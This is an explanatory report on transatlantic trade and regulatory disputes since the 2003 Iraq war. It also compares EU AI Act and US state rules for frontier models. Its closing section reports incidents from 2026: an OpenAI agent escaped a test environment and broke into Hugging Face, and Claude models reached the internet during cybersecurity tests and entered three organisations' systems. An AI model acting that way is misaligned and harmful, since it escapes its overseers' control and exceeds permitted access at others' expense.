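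The score for France and the United States was usually about 35 a quarter. It reached 124 in the first quarter of 2003 and was below average again by 2004. Between the last quarter of 2002 and the end of 2003, American exports to France were about 14 per cent lower than incomes and exchange rates would predict. This doesn't look like a penalty for opposing the war, because exports to Britain and Spain, which supported it, also fell short. In a comparison across all of America's trading partners, the shortfall was about 5 per cent for France, 11 per cent for Britain and larger still for Spain. A stricter version, which allows for each country's usual level of trade, puts the shortfall at about 8 per cent for both France and Britain. American exporters were having a poor year in much of Western Europe, including Britain, which had joined the invasion.

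In 2004 American trade and investment grew as fast with France as with Britain. US direct investment in France rose by 22 per cent, the largest percentage increase in Europe.

Philip Gordon, whose book blamed the crisis largely on bad handling, gave wider figures in E!Sharp's *The Dog That Has Not Barked* (2005). Trade in goods between the United States and Europe rose from $422 billion in 2000 to about $475 billion in 2004. Inflation accounts for most of that increase, since American consumer prices rose by nearly 10 per cent over the same four years. His investment figures are better evidence. More than 60 per cent of American direct investment since 2000 had gone to Europe, including a record of nearly $100 billion in 2003, although such totals include profits that companies left in their European subsidiaries.

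Gordon also described the case of Sodexho, a French catering company with an $881 million contract to feed US marines. In March 2003 members of Congress asked the Pentagon to cancel the contract. The Pentagon reviewed it and kept it. Sodexho employed 110,000 people in the United States, and $300 million of the contract was going to small, disadvantaged and minority-owned American businesses, which the members said they wanted to help. Chris Van Hollen, a congressman from Maryland, pointed out that foreign governments could cancel contracts with American companies in the same way.

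### Why companies and governments held back

Davis and Meunier explain the calm mainly by sunk costs, meaning money already spent that a company can't get back by leaving. An exporter has paid to learn about a foreign market and to build up distributors and repair services there, and a company that has built a factory abroad has sunk far more. Such companies will put up with a lot of bad news before they start again somewhere else. Much of the trade was also between related firms, such as a parent and its subsidiary, which have little reason to boycott each other. These firms accounted for 42.5 per cent of trade between the United States and France from 2003 to 2007.

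Governments had their own reasons for restraint. World trade rules forbid a country to raise tariffs on one partner over a foreign policy disagreement, and a government that tried would invite retaliation. Companies' expectations probably mattered too. France and the United States were still NATO allies, and Davis and Meunier suggest that companies saw no sign of a permanent break and so did not plan for one.

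This also explains why business did little to end the quarrel. Companies that were losing nothing had no reason to press their governments to reconcile. Some French wine and luxury-goods firms complained to Paris in early 2003, with no visible effect on Chirac. Business for Diplomatic Action never tried to change American foreign policy.

Sunk costs offer less protection in a dispute over AI. A carmaker that has built a plant in a country has a reason to stay there, but a developer that serves Europeans from American data centres has less to abandon if it stops.

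### Did Americans stop buying French goods?

Ordinary Americans were much angrier with France than the trade totals suggest. The share with a favourable view of the country in Gallup's polls fell from 83 per cent in February 2002 to 35 per cent in March 2003. Cafeterias in the House of Representatives renamed French fries "freedom fries", and the Fox News presenter Bill O'Reilly called for a boycott of French products. Economists have since reached conflicting conclusions about whether people joined the boycott.

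A boycott's effect should be easy to measure for wine, since most bottles show where they come from. Chavis and Leslie studied weekly supermarket sales in Boston, Houston, Los Angeles and San Diego, and estimated that the boycott cut sales of French wine by 13 per cent over the first six months after the war began. Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz (2007), in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003*, used data on nearly 4,700 wines, 923 of them French, and found no effect. France's share of supermarket wine revenue fell from 3.11 per cent in the sixteen weeks before the boycott to 2.55 per cent in the sixteen weeks after it started, but the drop disappeared when they allowed for seasonal buying and a longer decline in French wine's market share. Americans buy more French wine from November to early January, and the calls for a boycott came just after that.

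Whether Ashenfelter and colleagues find a boycott of French wine depends partly on when they start counting. Chavis and Leslie, in one of their two methods, counted only the first eight weeks of the war. Ashenfelter and colleagues started in late January, because newspapers and television were already discussing a boycott in February and coverage had faded by May. When they tried the later start on national totals, France's share fell by about 0.3 percentage points, a tenth of its usual level, even after allowing for holidays and the long decline. They suspect that opponents of the war bought extra French wine in February as a counter-protest and then needed less in the spring. This is possible, since February sales were unusually high, but nobody surveyed the buyers. In the data on individual wines, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

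The wine evidence makes a fall of 13 per cent look too high, but the margin of error around the national estimate allows for a loss of up to about 8 per cent.

Michaels and Zhi (2010), in *Freedom fries*, looked beyond wine and estimated that worsening attitudes cut trade between France and the United States by about 9 per cent. In an earlier draft, which put the estimate at 10 to 12 per cent, they compared France with other countries that used the euro, so exchange rates could not explain the difference. They made the comparison within narrow groups of goods, so a slump in one industry, such as aircraft, could not explain it either. France's share of American trade with the euro countries began to fall around the end of 2002, as opinion turned against France. Quantities fell, but prices hardly changed.

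The drop in trade was clear in goods that companies buy as inputs for their own products, even though customers would not know or care where those goods came from. The estimates for consumer goods were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Michaels and Zhi think the drop most likely came from managers, who may have trusted French suppliers less or become less willing to travel to Paris. Business travel from the United States to France fell about 18 percentage points more than travel to the rest of Western Europe. French goods would have had to become 1 to 6 per cent more expensive to cause the same drop in trade.

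The two broad studies' findings are closer than their titles imply. Davis and Meunier's strictest estimate also puts American exports to France about 8 per cent below the expected level and imports about 4 per cent below. They report no effect because the margins of error include zero and because trade with Britain did equally badly. Michaels and Zhi leave Britain out of their main comparison because it does not use the euro. They also compare the whole of 2003 to 2005 with the years before the dispute, while Davis and Meunier treat 2004 onwards as normal, so a lasting loss would show up more fully in Michaels and Zhi's results. American goods trade with France was worth about $46 billion in 2003, so even a 9 per cent loss would come to roughly $4 billion, less than 1 per cent of goods trade between the United States and Europe.

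The clearest evidence of a boycott comes from *French Roast* (Pandya and Venkatesan, 2016), which studied American supermarket brands whose names merely sounded French. Higher shipping costs or trouble at French companies couldn't affect these brands, so a fall in their sales would have to come from shoppers' feelings about France. According to the University of Virginia's *Study Tracks U.S. Boycott of French-Sounding Products During 2003 Iraq War*, the researchers asked people online which country they associated with each of more than 8,000 brands. About 850 were strongly associated with France, but French companies owned only 50. The researchers then compared each brand's sales in 1,110 supermarkets with the same week of 2002, which also deals with the holiday problem that complicates the wine studies. In the week ending 16 March, the strongly French-sounding brands lost an average of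 0.4 per cent of their market share, or about $43 million in sales. The falls were sharper in stores with a higher proportion of US citizens among their customers.

Some Americans did act on their feelings, and a few probably did so at work. But the effects were small and came from private decisions, and the people who tried to organise a boycott got much less than they asked for. A boycott of mustard and shampoo is also weak evidence of whether officials will cooperate on rules, which is the kind of spillover that matters most for AI.

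### Disputes over rules

Europe and the United States had many economic disputes in these years. *Transatlantic Economic Relations* (Pollack and Shaffer, 2006) describes several, including steel, aircraft and genetically modified foods, and finds little sign that Bush's election or the invasion of Iraq caused them. The disputes arose mainly from domestic pressures that had divided the two sides before the war.

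The steel dispute shows how little quarrels over trade had to do with the quarrel over Iraq. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel in March 2002, a year before the invasion, to help struggling American producers. The EU challenged them at the World Trade Organization, won, and threatened tariffs of its own. The ruling and the credible threat led Bush to withdraw his tariffs in December 2003, the same year that Washington was angriest with France and Germany. Britain was on the European side throughout, even after it joined the American invasion of Iraq, because the EU negotiates on trade as a single body.

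Pollack and Shaffer's conclusion fits that episode. They argue that power still matters in economic disputes, but that it comes from a side's market size and the strength of its institutions in the sector concerned, not from its military. If they are right, predicting a dispute over rules means asking who controls access to the market and who has an agency able to use that control.

### How the securities regulators came to terms

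The best example is stock market regulation. For decades the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had largely set the terms of cooperation with Europe. European companies that wanted to raise money on the New York Stock Exchange followed American rules. If they kept their accounts under another system, they also had to recalculate their main results under American accounting standards, an expensive process known as reconciliation. European officials disliked the arrangement but had little to bargain with, because their securities markets were mostly national and small.

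According to Posner (2009), in *Making Rules for Global Finance*, American officials became more accommodating in 2002 and 2003, European officials gained influence, and the two sides started adjusting their financial rules to each other. Posner calls it an unlikely moment for the change.

In July 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress gave Europeans a new grievance by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on auditing and company boards and applied them to foreign companies listed in America. In a speech that year, the SEC promised to build the new system "in concert with you, not impose our solutions on you", and it largely did so. One rule required the members of a company's audit committee, which oversees its accounts, to be independent of the company. Many German companies could not easily comply because German law puts employees' representatives on supervisory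 boards. In April 2003, within weeks of the invasion of Iraq, the SEC adopted the rule with an exemption that let those employees serve on audit committees.

In early 2004 the finance magazine CFO reported that diplomatic and trade relations were somewhat frosty, but that "transatlantic bonhomie" among securities regulators was at an all-time high. The SEC's chairman, William Donaldson, had just met his European counterparts in Brussels, where he stepped back from his agency's earlier unilateral approach.

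Accounting standards took longer to settle. In the same month as Sarbanes-Oxley, the EU adopted a law requiring its listed companies to use, from 2005, international accounting standards written by a private board in London. That autumn the American and international standard-setters agreed to bring their rules closer together. In 2005 the SEC published a plan to stop requiring foreign companies to reconcile their accounts with American standards, and in November 2007 it voted to drop the requirement for companies using the international standards. The EU formally accepted American standards for its own markets in December 2008.

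Regulators call this kind of decision equivalence, meaning that one regulator accepts another's different rules as good enough. European companies no longer had to prepare their results twice, but the SEC accepted the London board's international standards only without local changes. American companies still had to use American standards at home.

### Was European regulation the cause?

Posner attributes this to changes in the EU. In 1999 it set out a programme of common financial laws to replace a patchwork of national ones, and in 2001 it created a faster way of making them and a committee of its securities regulators. The new laws also affected American firms operating in Europe, which gave those firms a reason to want the two systems to be compatible. American officials now had a European counterpart to bargain with and interests at stake.

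The EU changed American financial regulation by setting a condition for its own market. In December 2002 it adopted a law on financial conglomerates that required foreign financial groups active in Europe to have supervision at home that covered the whole group, or face extra European requirements. The big American investment banks had no such supervision, so in 2004 the SEC offered to provide it through a voluntary programme, which the five largest joined.

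That programme also shows that an equivalence arrangement both sides accept can still supervise banks badly. By September 2008 Lehman Brothers had collapsed, and Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had been forced into sales. The SEC's chairman closed the programme that month and said that voluntary regulation did not work.

The timing supports Posner. The EU's reforms came before the American change of approach, and regulatory relations improved while diplomatic relations were getting worse, so warmer diplomacy can't be the cause. But American regulators might have become more open to foreign standards whatever the EU did. The Enron and WorldCom scandals had damaged the reputation of American accounting, and Sarbanes-Oxley ordered the SEC to study a system based more on principles than on detailed rules, which would be closer to the international approach. By 2007 regulators were also worried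 that companies were choosing to list in London instead of New York. That worry partly fits Posner's account, since European markets were becoming a serious alternative, but it is about competition for business rather than the EU's power to make rules. With one case and several plausible causes, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

The years after the 2008 financial crisis offer a further test, because the EU had more regulatory power by then than in 2003. The EU and the United States both wrote extensive new rules for banks and markets, and the rules clashed. *Regulatory power, post-crisis transatlantic disputes and the network structure of the financial industry* (2017) traces the disputes to the effects that each side's domestic reforms had abroad, and argues that the international finance industry actively helped settle them. The hardest dispute to settle concerned clearing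 houses, which stand between the buyers and sellers of derivatives, and the two sides reached a deal only in 2016. *Muscle Matters* (2025) covers eleven areas of financial regulation and finds that in the largest group of them, both sides had made adjustments by 2020.

This mostly agrees with Posner, since two strong regulators clashed and then accommodated each other, though it took most of a decade. Companies working on both sides also wanted a settlement and pushed for one, a condition that is less obvious in his account of 2002 and 2003.

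Financial regulators quarrelled more under Barack Obama than they had in 2003, even though relations between governments were much better. In 2003 they had cooperated despite the diplomatic tension. In both periods, what the regulators did followed from the rules each side had recently made and what those rules cost companies on the other side.

Cooperation was likely to survive in finance because firms wanted compatible rules and regulators had worked together for years. The disputes over steel and modified crops had no such advantages, so Pollack and Shaffer's finding that they owed little to Iraq is stronger evidence. Together with the trade figures, it makes a fairly strong case that security and regulatory relations developed independently in 2003.

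### Where the tracks met

The separation was incomplete where the government was the buyer or the product was a weapon. Trade in ordnance between France and the United States fell sharply in both directions, according to Michaels and Zhi's draft, although ordnance had made up less than 1 per cent of American imports from France. In December 2003 the Bush administration barred French and German companies from contracts to rebuild Iraq. Gordon, who was otherwise reassuring, was certain that French firms would win no major American defence contracts while Bush and Chirac were at odds. He also noted British Aerospace's worry that Congress might respond to the EU's plan to lift its arms embargo on China by cutting European firms off from American defence technology. Davis and Meunier likewise named government purchasing and regulation as areas where political conflict might still lead to discrimination,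 though the SEC's behaviour in 2003 is evidence against this in regulation.

Accounting standards have no military use, so the Pentagon had no reason to care which ones a German company followed. The same developer often sells frontier models to companies for office work and to armed forces for military work. A dispute over how a Frankfurt bank may use a model could run much as the accounting dispute did. If Washington treats the model as defence technology, the ordnance case is the closer precedent from 2003.

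## Transatlantic rule disputes that lasted

The dispute over accounting standards ended in about five years, partly because companies wanted a settlement and most voters had no opinion. A few other disputes over rules have lasted for decades, through good and bad relations between governments.

Young (2023), in *The transatlantic regulatory relationship*, counted only four such disputes between the EU and the US in more than 27 years of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which rules on trade complaints between governments. The US complained about the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, its halt on approving genetically modified crops and its ban on chicken washed with antimicrobial treatments. The EU complained about an American ban on poultry imports. Neither side pursued its poultry case. Lesser grievances were also uncommon. Governments notify the WTO of new regulations, and from 1995 to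 2007 the US Trade Representative named only 28 of the EU's 676 notified rules as trade barriers, just over 4 per cent. The EU named 33 of 2,275 American rules, just over 1 per cent.

These figures are a good reason not to expect a trade war over AI rules, but they are poor evidence on whether the rules will differ. They count complaints, and a government may put up with a foreign rule it dislikes because complaining rarely works. Young notes that even the winners of WTO cases gained little. WTO rules also barely cover services, so the longest transatlantic dispute over rules, about personal data, is not among the four. Young thinks both sides largely accept that their rules will go on differing, because the differences come from domestic politics. Two sets of AI rules could therefore last for decades with little conflict.

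Companies would still pay for differences between the rules. According to a 2011 Congressional Research Service paper, *Transatlantic Regulatory Cooperation*, one American truck maker designed a model to sell in Europe as well as at home. This took 100 unique parts, an extra $42 million and 130 more people, and the truck was no safer. The example came from a trade association, which had an incentive to pick a striking one.

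### Genetically modified crops

Scientists alter the genes of genetically modified crops, for example so that the plants survive a weedkiller. The EU requires a separate approval for each variety, and in the late 1990s the approvals stopped. The EU did not put the halt into law and denied that it existed. Several member states also banned varieties that the EU had already approved.

On 13 May 2003, less than eight weeks after the invasion of Iraq, the United States and Canada began WTO cases against the EU over its halt in approving genetically modified products. Argentina followed the next day. The United States and Canada dated the halt to October 1998, and Canada had refused to join the invasion, which suggests that the cases were not simply part of the quarrel over Iraq, despite their timing.

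After more than three years, the WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 and that this had caused "undue delays", according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. It also found undue delays for 24 of the 27 individual products in the complaint. It ruled against the national bans because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments.

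The United States had won less than it seemed. *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a trade-law blog's summary of the panel's interim report, listed questions that the panel had declined to examine, including whether the crops were safe and whether the EU had the right to require approval before sale. The EU had broken the rules by handling applications too slowly, so it could comply by processing them, however strict its test.

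The deadline for compliance passed in January 2008, and the United States asked for permission to retaliate. The EU objected and the matter went to arbitration, but within weeks both governments asked the arbitrator to stop work. The United States kept the right to restart the proceedings in agreed circumstances. Nearly nineteen years later, USTR still lists the case as "pending".

The EU lifted the moratorium, but Young reports that its approvals for sale are still slower than the United States would like, that approvals for cultivation have stalled, and that member states can still ban varieties the EU has approved. American farmers remain annoyed, though the subject no longer causes much political trouble. Better relations did not lead the EU to loosen its rules. In 2015, when Barack Obama was president and Europeans liked him far more than they had liked Bush, the EU made it easier for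 member states to ban the growing of these crops.

### Hormone-treated beef

Washington applied more pressure over beef. The EU bans meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States won its WTO case against the ban in the 1990s and then imposed tariffs on European goods to force the EU to lift it. The EU revised the ban but kept its substance, and Washington eventually settled for a quota for selling hormone-free American beef in Europe.

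Bush's steel tariffs lasted less than two years. He had imposed them on his own authority and could withdraw them the same way. The beef ban was a law with wide public support, and politicians had very little to gain from repealing it. This is a plausible explanation for why the ban lasted longer, though two cases are too few to prove it.

More recent events fit this pattern. In May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed on legislation to remove import duties on American goods, as part of a trade deal from the year before. USTR welcomed this but said that the EU still had to address non-tariff barriers and regulatory matters, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026). Governments can trade one tariff cut for another, but Young points out that they can't do the same with regulations, because the harm to trade is usually a side effect of some other aim, such as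 food safety, which the government would have to give up as well.

### Two failed agreements on personal data

Since 1995 EU law has in principle allowed companies to send personal data only to countries that protect it adequately. Europe treats privacy as a fundamental right, while the United States treats it as a matter of consumer protection and has no general federal privacy law, as Gundani-Charumbira explains. American technology companies wanted to process Europeans' data in the United States, so the two sides needed an arrangement that would satisfy EU law.

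In July 2000 the European Commission accepted a scheme called Safe Harbor, under which it treated American companies as giving personal data adequate protection if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles. The scheme survived the Iraq dispute. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting. Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the data protection regulator in Ireland, where Facebook had its European subsidiary.

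The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015. In *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), the court found that the scheme bound companies but not the American government, and that companies had to disregard its protections wherever they conflicted with US national security requirements. Europeans also had no legal means of seeing or correcting the data that American agencies held on them. The judges held that a foreign country's data protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and every later agreement has had to meet that standard.

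Privacy Shield, adopted in 2016, had stricter rules for companies and an ombudsperson to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance. It lasted until July 2020, when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland and Maximillian Schrems* that American surveillance programmes still went beyond what was strictly necessary. The court also found that the ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not give the intelligence services binding orders. Companies could still send data abroad under standard contracts, but they had to check whether the law there would let the recipient honour the contract, and stop if it would not.

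These agreements failed because a private citizen challenged them in court, not because of the state of diplomatic relations. Safe Harbor fell while Barack Obama was president, and Privacy Shield, which his officials had negotiated, fell under Donald Trump. In both cases the two governments agreed with each other.

### The third agreement in late 2026

The Data Privacy Framework dates from July 2023. Companies again volunteer to follow a set of principles, and the main change is in what the American government must do. An executive order by President Joe Biden limited intelligence gathering to what is necessary and proportionate. It also led to a Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the intelligence agencies. Nash (2025) observes in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that any president could revoke the order at will. The framework also relies on the Privacy and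 Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Trump fired the board's three Democratic members early in his second term, which left it without a quorum, and by June 2026 a lawsuit over the firings had reached the Supreme Court.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court, the court below the Court of Justice, to annul the framework. The General Court refused in September 2025. It found the Review Court independent enough, and held that bulk data collection does not need a court's approval in advance if a court can review it afterwards. Latombe appealed in October. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists his four grounds, which include the rules for appointing and dismissing the Review Court's judges and the US president's power to make secret changes to the limits on bulk collection.

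Even a ruling in the framework's favour might not settle the matter. Nash explains that the General Court could judge only whether the Commission's decision was lawful when adopted in 2023, so it did not consider what Trump had done since.

A new objection arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the whole framework had collapsed, because the EU's treaties require an independent authority to oversee data protection and the Commission's decision had relied on the FTC 259 times. Only a unanimous vote of the member states could change the treaties.

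Schrems's group is preparing to sue, so it puts its case as strongly as it can. The officials who run the framework have an interest in defending it, and they are confident. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes the American director of the programme, who saw no practical effect because the FTC could still police companies' promises. A Commission official said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than the American government's access to data. That distinction is fair, since government access brought down the earlier agreements. But the treaties' demand for independent oversight covers companies too, and the board that Trump emptied does oversee intelligence agencies. In July the EU's data protection regulators had asked the Commission for a review.

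By mid-November 2026 the framework was still in force, with more than 3,700 participating organisations. The Court of Justice had not yet ruled on Latombe's appeal, and Schrems's lawyers were still drafting a new complaint.

### Why passenger data was easier to settle

Both failed agreements ran into the same problem. American security agencies can demand data that EU law requires companies to protect, and a company's promise to protect the data doesn't exempt it from those demands. Airlines had a very similar problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the governments reached an agreement that lasted.

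In late 2001 Congress required airlines flying to or from the United States to hand over passenger records, including names, credit card details and meal preferences. Airlines that refused risked heavy fines and the loss of their landing rights, but complying could break European privacy law. Tukdi (2007), in *Transatlantic Turbulence*, describes nearly two years of negotiation between the Commission and American customs officials. The talks continued through the worst of the Iraq dispute and produced an agreement in May 2004.

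The European Parliament challenged the 2004 agreement on sharing airline passenger data with the United States, and the Court of Justice annulled it in 2006. The judges ruled that the Commission had used its economic policy powers for a matter of criminal law, and did not decide whether the agreement protected privacy adequately. The two sides missed the court's deadline of 1 October for a replacement, reached a temporary arrangement five days later and concluded a seven-year agreement in July 2007.

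The Council of the European Union's *2007 PNR Agreement* (2007), which covered passenger name records (PNR), gave preventing terrorism as an aim of both sides. It settled the legal difficulty by providing that the US Department of Homeland Security "is deemed to ensure an adequate level of protection". The safeguards were in a letter from the department, which planned to keep the data in active use for seven years and in storage for another eight. Neither document gave passengers enforceable rights. The department also said it expected Europeans not to ask for stricter protection than they applied to their own passenger records.

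A shared fear of terrorism made this deal possible, but European airlines also could not wait, because they risked losing their landing rights. The 2006 ruling also moved the subject into an area of EU law where national governments decided and Parliament had little say. This resembles NATO's change of committee in February 2003, though a court ordered the EU's change. Such a deal would be harder to reach today, because a 2009 treaty change gave Parliament a veto over these agreements, and in 2017 the Court of Justice rejected a draft passenger-data agreement with Canada on privacy grounds.

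The two cases differ in who wanted the security agencies to have the data. European governments were also hunting terrorists and could use what the Americans learned from passenger records. Intelligence agencies' access to Facebook messages was a side effect of a commercial arrangement, and the EU had not agreed to it. Security interests could therefore help settle a dispute over AI rules if both sides wanted the same thing from a developer, but they would make it worse if one government required the developer to hand over what the other required it to protect.

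### What a new leader can change

Leaders can most easily end a conflict that a leader created by order, as with the steel tariffs. Biden used an executive order to ease the clash between American surveillance and European privacy law, after two earlier agreements that lacked such an order had failed. But the next president can undo an executive order. No leader alone can remove conflicting duties that are set by statute.

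When rules differ, a company can often follow the stricter one and sell the same product in both markets. Disputes are more likely to last when following one side's rule means breaking the other's, as happens with some car parts and happened to the airlines in 2003.

A rule's supporters also remain when a new leader takes office. In 2011 the Congressional Research Service thought the regulatory gap would probably persist until political support for regulation and public attitudes to risk converged on the two sides. Young doubts that fixed attitudes explain much. The EU is stricter about genetically modified crops, but the United States is stricter about choking hazards in food and fine particles in the air, and until about 1990 it was generally stricter on consumer and environmental protection. His evidence better explains how the differences began than why they last. Once a rule exists,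 the people it protects will defend it, even if it came about by accident. European governments gave up very little on beef under American tariffs, and they would have had even less reason to compromise with a friendlier American president.

Leaders have even less control over courts. The Commission has wanted data to flow to the United States since 2000 and has had willing partners in Washington for most of that time, but it can't overrule the Court of Justice. An American president can make the court more likely to uphold the data agreement by strengthening its safeguards, or less likely by firing the people who run them.

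Regulators must also trust each other's enforcement before they will accept each other's rules, and building that trust usually takes years. In 1998 the EU and the US agreed to accept each other's product certifications in six sectors, but only three of the arrangements came into operation. Under an aviation safety agreement concluded in 2011, the American regulator only gradually came to rely on the authorities in every EU country. From 2013 to 2016 the two sides negotiated a broad trade agreement with the backing of Obama and European leaders, but they did not agree to accept each other's car safety rules. Those rules were largely equivalent in effect, though they differed in important areas.

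Young finds that cooperation ordered from the top has mostly failed, and that regulators have done better when they saw a benefit for themselves and took the lead. In March 2017, six weeks after Trump first took office, the US Food and Drug Administration announced an agreement with its European counterpart to rely on each other's drug factory inspections. Both agencies were short of inspectors' time, and the agreement let them send staff where they were needed more.

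## How far EU and US rules for frontier models differ

Regulators can rely on each other's work only where their rules impose much the same requirements, as those for frontier models increasingly do. The EU's AI Act and the laws of three American states all require developers to write a safety plan, assess their most capable models for large-scale dangers and report serious incidents. The rules differ more on supervision. The European Commission can demand access to a model, test it, order changes and take it off the market, while officials in the three states can do little more than check that a company has published the right documents and followed its own plan.

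### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act classifies models partly by the computing power used to train them, measured in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises makers of general-purpose models, generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A systemic-risk model is one whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then notify the Commission. The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the category, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

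The American threshold is higher than the EU's. California, New York and Illinois all set it at 10²⁶ operations and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have all the duties of a systemic-risk developer in the EU and none under the three state laws. The difference matters less for the largest American developers, because their newest models are probably above both thresholds.

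The EU also covers a broader range of harms. Its definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, includes harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) deals only with catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A model that manipulated millions of voters could therefore pose a systemic risk under the EU definition, but probably not a catastrophic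 risk under the Illinois one.

### What the AI Act and the Code of Practice require

Under the EU AI Act, makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of each model's training data. Article 55 also requires makers of systemic-risk models to evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft and tampering.

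Those duties take up less than a page and leave unclear how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and most of the large American developers signed it in 2025. Its safety and security chapter singles out four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory writes a framework explaining how it will measure these risks and what level it will accept. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable.

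The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless the company can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or that it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. A company has two days to file a first incident report if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious damage to health, property or the environment.

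Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. Under *Article 55*, a developer that does not follow an approved code must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. Developers outside the Code therefore have more to explain, and the Commission decides whether their explanation is adequate.

### Powers that began in August 2026

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until the AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Office's powers to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, impose fines and require a company to reduce a risk. The most severe step, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, is to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before that, the Office can hold a "structured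 dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises from those talks legally binding.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also lets the Commission fine a company for withholding documents, supplying misleading information or refusing access to its model, so refusing to cooperate could cost as much as breaking a safety duty.

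In July, the European Commission set out its procedures in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for a model's source code and its weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and the part a thief would most want. It can request the same access the company's own employees have, and can require the company to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if a first look suggests a breach. A company that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to respond and a right to see the evidence behind them.

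These are strong powers on paper, but the AI Office has few people to use them. Only 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety when the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, answered a question about staffing in the European Parliament earlier in 2026. The Office also gets advice from a panel of 60 independent scientists and can hire outside experts to evaluate models. Even so, much of the system depends on what developers report about themselves. The same complaint appeared in an open letter to EU leaders in November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Its signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results.

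### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In the same summer, the EU loosened other parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament passed it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it came into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028.

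The Omnibus brought Europe somewhat closer to the American position on AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. But it left the duties of frontier developers unchanged, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the changes. It also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems built on a model from the same company, such as a developer's own chatbot, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National authorities would otherwise have shared this supervision. The Office may also inspect these systems on site.

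The gap over frontier models is slightly wider than it was before the EU simplified its AI Act. The change shows that legislators can amend the Act within about eight months of a proposal when companies, national governments and most of Parliament want it. But the rules they relaxed mostly burdened European companies that use AI, while the rules for models fall mainly on American companies.

### The first case

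In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said its Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and got into the systems of three other organisations. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Euronext.

The AI Office's first formal step was broader than these two cases. In August it sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered the documents insufficient and demanded more in October. In a speech, Virkkunen described questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use the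 models (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By November, according to Uuk, the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how each company had changed its safety practices.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could open that month or in January (as cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

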